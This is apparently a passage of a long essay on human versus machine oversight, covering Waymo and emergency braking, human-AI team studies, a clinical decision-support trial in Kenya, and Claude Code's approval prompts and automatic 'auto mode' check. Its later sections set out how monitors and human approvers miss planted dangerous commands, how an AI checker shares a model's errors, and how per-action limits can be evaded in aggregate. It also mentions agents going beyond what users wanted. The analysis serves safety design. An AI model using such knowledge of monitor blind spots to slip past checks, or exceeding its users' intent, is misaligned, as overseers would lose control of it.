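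IIHS president David Harkey, who had compared partial automation to heated seats, was much more positive about Waymo. The evidence supports his conclusion in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

### Why 91% and 50% are not rival scores

Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while AEB roughly halves such crashes. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that replacing the driver works almost twice as well as backing her up.

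The AEB figure compares drivers who have the system with similar drivers who don't, so it estimates what the backup adds. Waymo's figure compares an entire driverless operation with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, people in old cars and people who already have AEB. Suppose, for illustration, that three in ten human-driven cars had AEB and that it halved the rate at which they hit the vehicle ahead. Drivers with AEB would then have had about 0.25 such crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.04 is 84% lower than that, which is the fairer comparison for someone choosing between the two designs.

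Waymo's figure is also based on two crashes, so the true reduction could be as small as 63% or as large as 98%. We can recalculate it with quasi-induced exposure, the method used for most AEB estimates. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because each of these crashes has one striking car and one struck car. This gives a reduction of 85%, but with so few crashes it could be as low as about 32%.

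Waymo's advantage is clearer in the total crash rate. Front-to-rear crashes made up 31% of the human drivers' crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data. Even if none of the cars had AEB, adding it to all of them and halving those crashes would cut the total by only about 16%. A driver with today's AEB would still crash much more often than Waymo's software on these streets. A more capable backup, such as the one Toyota imagined in Guardian, might close the gap, but nobody has crash records for one.

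### When people and AI work together

A person who keeps control could still use the better machine's advice. Ideally, she would follow it when it was right, overrule it when it was wrong, and so do better than she or the machine could alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

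The result depended on which partner was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

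In a task with two possible answers, overruling the AI improves the score only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. The people reading hotel reviews were barely better than guessing, so they replaced more correct answers than wrong ones.

These experiments used older AI, but the problem remains with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and humans checked only a small part of their work. Still,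 the two sets of studies are largely separate and found effects in the same direction.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore evidence against always leaving the final decision to the weaker partner. They count less against AEB, because it brakes without waiting for the driver to agree.

Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their judgements towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident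 that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes in using the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to three to one. If the AI also puts the odds at three to one because it has picked up the same shadow, the right estimate is still about 75%. A radiologist who treats the two as separate evidence multiplies the odds to nine to one and becomes 90% sure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory around this error, in which the overlap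 between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether advice improves or impairs the person's decisions.

The group concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. The breast-screening trials were more encouraging and showed that assistance can work, but those programmes carefully controlled when radiologists saw the software's result and what happened when it differed from their own.

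Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a division of cases on a simpler task, in which members of the public judged whether statements were true:

| Who decides | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
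| AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People improved accuracy mainly by taking the cases the AI was unsure about. Showing them the AI's estimate for those cases made almost no difference. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In a projection for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design still sent some cases to people but was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The projection assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

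Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar also recommend dividing the work in medical imaging, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams that split a task into parts did better than those that didn't. This finding was exploratory, and the tasks that researchers chose to split may have differed in other ways.

### What happened to chess teams

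Computers have already overtaken humans at chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

In 2005, an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs running three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, attributed their win to their method of working with the machines. People often cited the story to argue that a person plus a machine would beat a machine alone.

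It is much weaker evidence now. Rating lists put the best programs roughly 800 points above the best human player. Human and computer ratings aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that size implies that the person would score about one point in a hundred games. Someone that far behind should almost never overrule the program's move.

Correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, is a partial test of whether people can still improve on a stronger machine. If skilled players still added much, they should beat opponents who merely copy a program, but the great majority of top-level games end in draws. This suggests they add little, although perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway, which would hide small improvements. Teams of people and programs beat the best machines for some years, but only while people still understood something about the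 game that the programs didn't.

### Reasons to keep a person in charge anyway

A person with little real control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, as Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. After the fatal Uber test crash in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the woman supervising the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. One argument for keeping a person at the wheel, even when software drives better, is that somebody has to answer for a crash. Because the blame can fall on someone with so little control, this is a good argument against making people supervise software.

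A person who is actually driving can fairly be held responsible, but so can a company that runs a driverless fleet, if outsiders can find out what happened. At present, outsiders often lack that information. Companies don't have to report their driverless mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions had redactions. Cruise did not fully report how its car had injured the pedestrian. Regulators could fix much of this by requiring better data, without requiring a human driver.

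Another argument for keeping people in charge is that they can handle situations that are new to the software. The radiology experiment shows that people can have useful information that a machine lacks. But Waymo's record already includes any crashes caused by strange situations in Phoenix or San Francisco, and Waymo still crashed less than human drivers. The argument is stronger for places and conditions outside that record, such as a new city or heavy snow, and for disasters too rare to appear in 50 million miles. It is also stronger for errors that repeat across a fleet, since a software flaw in reading a new kind of road sign could affect every car that passes it, rather than just one driver.

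This is a reason to expand driverless service slowly and keep it out of conditions it doesn't yet handle well. Where the software already has a good record, this would justify keeping people in charge only if the software's rare failures did more harm than the ordinary crashes it prevents.

People also lose skills they don't use, and they may need those skills when the machine fails. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients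 before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed as well. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those that used AI, which was 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill alone wouldn't obviously explain that, unless the doctors had also become less careful when the software was on. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain both falls.

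If the loss of skill is real, it counts against machine backup as well as against replacing people. The Polish doctors stayed in charge throughout. They moved the camera, looked at the screen and decided what to remove, while the software only highlighted areas on the screen. Keeping people in charge may therefore not be enough to preserve their skill, and they may also need regular practice without help. AEB is less likely to erode skill than software that highlights things all day, because drivers almost never see it act.

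Finally, people might not consent to being driven, or to sharing the road with cars that have no driver. In 2019, Toyota asked how long the public would take to accept crashes "with no one at the wheel", even if there were fewer of them. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

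Adkins has a point about consistency, but a lower crash rate can't settle who gets to decide. A passenger can choose a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian has no say in whether one drives past her, or whether a drunk driver does. Consent is a good reason to let people keep driving their own cars and to give elected bodies a say in where driverless cars operate, but not to require a human driver in every car.

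### Software with a machine check and people on call

Software that drives better than people can still have a backup. Toyota proposed running Guardian alongside driverless systems, including other companies', as a check "from another point of view". Waymo's safety report describes a similar backup, a separate collision-avoidance system that can slow or stop the car if the main software misses something.

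Unlike a human supervisor, a machine check doesn't get bored as the main software improves, but it can catch that software's failures only if it doesn't fail in the same situations. Toyota was developing Guardian and Chauffeur from the same underlying technology, and in its 2017 research car they shared sensors. Guardian would probably be a more independent check on another company's software than on Toyota's own.

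False activations also become a bigger problem as the primary driver improves. In the earlier example, AEB braked for three real dangers and two harmless situations per million miles, so 60% of its braking was justified. If software took over the driving and made a tenth as many dangerous errors, the same AEB would brake for 0.3 real dangers and still two harmless situations, unless smoother driving made those rarer. Only 13% of its braking would then be justified. A check on a very good driver must therefore require stronger evidence before it acts, or act more gently.

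People can still help with decisions that don't have to be made within seconds. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) describes how a car can send a question to a remote worker when its software can't tell with confidence, for example, which lane is open at roadworks. The worker looks at the camera views and answers or suggests a path. The software keeps control of the car and can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers the car from a distance. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal crash data don't distinguish remote assistance from remote driving.

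The remote worker has a much easier job than someone supervising a Level 2 car, because the car alerts her when it needs help and she doesn't have to watch miles of good driving to catch one error. This resembles the fact-checking design in which AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. It also has the same weakness, because nobody is alerted when the software is confident and wrong. The machine check has to catch those errors. Waymo's crash record covers the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much either kind of backup contributes.

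Requests for human help can also arrive all at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software could treat those junctions as four-way stops, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and so many cars sent requests that some waited in the road and added to the congestion. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer, about 17 people will be busy at any moment. If each car sends one every five minutes, 200 people will be busy. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which left more of these decisions to the software.

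## What the evidence suggests for human oversight of AI

AI systems now write software, check diagnoses and carry out tasks on people's behalf. The choice between machine backup and human backup arises for them too, and there are four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | In driving | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person works and AI checks | AEB | Software that warns a clinician of a likely error |
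| AI works and a person watches continuously | Partial automation | A programmer who approves each action of a coding agent |
| AI works, an independent automatic check can stop it, and a person decides at set points | Waymo's taxis, with their collision-avoidance system and remote workers | A coding agent whose risky actions a second program can block |
| AI works alone within limits | Chauffeur as Toyota intended it | A coding agent confined to a sealed-off part of a computer |

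A coding agent is AI that writes software, runs commands and changes files by itself.

### A person works and AI checks

AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, is the closest thing to AEB built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. As the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review each part in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer can ignore the bell but has to acknowledge the pop-up, and can then still leave everything unchanged.

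Time quotes a description of the tool as a safety net that gives only "corrective nudges", much as Pratt described Guardian. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer said it helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the officers access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran without showing its alerts. Physicians who didn't know about the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of visits:

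| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. This is a useful improvement, but most errors remained. The physicians judged written notes, and AI Consult encouraged officers to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

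At first, the officers mostly didn't act on the red alerts, and 35% to 40% of visits ended with one unresolved, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits among officers who could see them and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching probably explains only part of the improvement, because Penda also fixed faults that had delayed alerts or sometimes kept them from appearing.

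An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. A machine backup therefore needs to run automatically, as AEB does, and people have to act on what it finds.

The green tick is more doubtful. Penda added it because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. But physicians still found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended in green, so an officer who takes the tick as approval will often be wrong. The readers in Alberdi's study made a similar mistake when the software left a cancer unmarked.

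The officers seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall among officers who couldn't see the alerts. The Polish colonoscopy study found the opposite effect. However, part of what the officers learned may have been how to write notes that avoided red alerts.

Korom and colleagues found that about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients, so the study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better.

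A randomised trial in 2026 was designed to settle this question. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda officers and had experts judge whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (2.2% of patients) than without it (2.0%). Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers reversed the direction of the effect, with the odds of failure 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

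The trial did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. But most patients in primary care recover anyway, so even a real improvement in care would change the overall failure rate little. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting a modest effect on serious outcomes could require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

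Agweyu's group also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, yet officers followed it fully in only 20% and ignored it in 23%. The trial gave officers no incentives to heed the alerts. If, for illustration, the software flagged 70% of dangerous errors and officers corrected a fifth of those, 86% of the errors would go uncorrected, even though the software flagged most of them.

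AEB avoids this problem by braking without the driver's agreement. Software that could block a prescription would also prevent more errors, but about 4% of the red alerts in the trial gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. One officer in the earlier study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting too much to keep medicine down. Software that can block treatment would therefore have to meet the conditions for a safe override, including a clear way to cancel the block.

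### AI works and a person watches

Until recently, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked most users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate that high doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of actions if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. To find out whether people catch dangerous actions, testers have to plant some, as Volvo did with its inflatable car.

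Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

These testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing at stake, so programmers protecting their own work may do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who clicked fastest may also have got through the most requests.

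Unlike Volvo's drivers, who had three seconds to react, the testers could take as long as they liked over a command that was right in front of them. More time is therefore not enough to make people good supervisors if almost everything they review is harmless.

Experience may help people oversee AI agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned when to check on the agent, but they also leave more to it, so there is more for them to interrupt. The report doesn't show how many dangerous actions they miss.

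*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume people can do this, while the evidence suggests that people can't. The policies then let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm, because a person was supposed to prevent it. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) adds that oversight is hard in practice because overseers have many cases to review and little time for each.

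Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. The screening trials suggest that people can supervise software when they have time, regular practice and a chance to judge for themselves. An organisation that wants people to watch AI should therefore check whether its supervisors have all three, and measure how many planted errors they catch.

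### AI works, a check can stop it, and a person decides at set points

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a check called auto mode would replace most permission requests by default for many Claude Code users. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and after repeated blocks it returns the decision to the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's counts also show how often the check and the testers failed together:

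| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were apparently also harder for people to spot. Having a tester approve every action as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

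The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the check's blocks would be justified. But a needless block does little harm here, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

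People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them fewer, more interesting questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones, since many rejections may be about taste.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Carefully reviewing a few important changes is a different job from answering hundreds of requests, as people did in the experiment where they caught so little. Nobody has yet planted dangerous errors in such reviews to measure how much better people do.

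### How independent one AI system is of another

If the automatic check and the AI doing the work are both language models, they may make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. The measure they built on compares *c*, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, with *c*₀, the share expected if their errors were independent:

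similarity = (*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *c*₀ is 82%. If the observed *c* is 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so when one errs, the other also errs 55% of the time instead of 10%. Goel's version also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is.

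Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in other collections of models, the largest with 349. So as AI improves, an AI checker may share more of the mistakes of the model it checks, and using a checker from another company may not solve this.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had been more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

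The Penda study may contain another example. Physicians rating the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, but GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, found 22% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest the gap could exist because officers had been writing notes for an AI checker.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation when it compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters. That comparison probably overstates how much the models share flaws. If three good forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error without sharing any flaw. The human figures also come from other research.

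The evidence is still indirect, because none of these studies tested a model watching an agent at work. The models in Goel's study answered multiple-choice questions. The study also can't establish that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody could make a model less similar without changing its abilities.

Anthropic's check is itself a Claude model, and it still caught most of the dangerous commands in the experiment. But researchers had planted those commands, so the experiment couldn't reveal mistakes that the agent and the check are both prone to make. The 52 real cases test this better. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands, though with so few real cases the difference could be due to chance.

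A designer can make a check more independent by giving it different information or by using something other than a language model, such as a payment limit, a software test or a password the agent doesn't have. These checks can fail too, but probably not because the agent has misunderstood its instructions.

### AI works alone within limits

Such limits can also replace supervision. A coding agent can work in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer from which it can't reach anything important. Nobody has to catch its errors as they happen, because those errors can't do serious harm before someone inspects the result.

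The limits have to hold whatever the AI does. They also have to cover the total effect of its actions, as the MCAS crashes showed. For example, an agent limited to $50 per payment can still spend $50,000 in a thousand payments.

Sandboxes limit how much important work an agent can do. Anthropic points out that each new ability has to be set up, and that tasks requiring access to a network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

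When the work itself has to affect the outside world, the case for letting AI work unsupervised depends on its record under the same conditions. Waymo's crash rate is such a record for city streets in a few places, although its cars can also get help from people. A breast-screening programme that let software clear mammograms on its own would have to decide how many missed cancers it could accept.

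### When nobody wants to do the work

The strongest objection to having a person do the work while software backs her up is that people use agents to avoid doing the work. Automatic emergency braking adds nothing to a driver's job, because she was going to drive anyway. But someone who asks an agent to write a program would lose most of the benefit if she had to write it herself while the agent checked it, and she may not know how to write it.

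Approving every step is a burden too. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that frequent approval requests keep people from starting a large task and walking away. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says he doesn't want to "click approve all the time" and often runs three or four sessions at once. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Like drivers who switch off annoying lane-keeping assistance, people may turn off oversight they find too tiresome.

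Research on human-AI teams found that keeping a person primary can also make the work worse when the AI is better at it. So for many tasks, a company that offered AI only as a backup to a person would lose its customers to one that offered an agent, and some of those customers would be right to leave.

This objection doesn't support having a person back up the AI. Someone who doesn't want to do the work is unlikely to want to watch it closely, and nobody can closely watch four sessions at once. If the person won't do the work, the realistic options are an automatic check with a few human decisions, or strict limits on the AI.

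People will also keep doing plenty of work for now. A clinical officer has to examine the patient and explain the treatment, whatever the software can do. Where a person is working anyway, software can back them up, just as it can back up a driver. In the 2026 trial, running the language model cost about four US cents per patient.

People can also stay primary for part of a task by deciding what the agent should do and letting it carry out the plan. The engineer who runs several sessions at once still reviews work that affects other teams. But people can't catch mistakes in carrying out a plan by approving it beforehand, and they may stop reading plans carefully once most of them are good. This keeps some important decisions with people, but the rest of the work still needs a check.

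### An example: paying invoices

Suppose a firm pays 10,000 invoices a month (all numbers here are invented). A clerk takes six minutes per invoice and gets 1% wrong, while an AI agent gets 0.3% wrong. A wrong payment costs the firm $500 on average, and the clerk's time costs $30 an hour.

An automatic check stops 60% of wrong payments and 1% of correct ones, and the clerk takes ten minutes to resolve each payment it stops. If she instead has to approve every payment the agent makes, she spends 15 seconds on each and catches 15% of the wrong ones.

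| Arrangement | Clerk's hours | Wrong payments left | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk pays, software checks | 1,027 | 40 | $50,800 |
| Agent pays, clerk approves each payment | 42 | 25.5 | $14,000 |
| Agent pays, check stops some, clerk decides those | 20 | 12 | $6,600 |
| Agent pays alone | 0 | 30 | $15,000 |

The third arrangement is the best here. The first would become cheaper only if the agent got more than about 2.5% of invoices wrong, two and a half times the clerk's rate. The result also depends on the check being independent of the agent. If the check shared the agent's weaknesses and caught only 20% of its errors, the cost would rise to about $12,500, not much less than having the clerk approve everything.

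The firm also has to decide which payments the clerk should examine even if the check lets them through. Suppose that she can work out a payment from the original documents in 20 minutes, without seeing the agent's answer, and that she catches 80% of the remaining errors this way. Her time costs $10, and the chance that a payment is still wrong after the check is 0.12%. Her review is worth the cost if

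0.0012 × 0.8 × cost of an error > $10

or when an error would cost more than about $10,400. She should therefore review the few payments where a mistake would be that expensive and leave the rest to the agent and the check. If the agent's error rate later fell to 0.1% and the check still caught 60% of its errors, the threshold would rise to about $31,000. The firm should raise it only after measuring how many errors still get through, because a check that worked well on the agent's old mistakes may miss more of the ones that remain.
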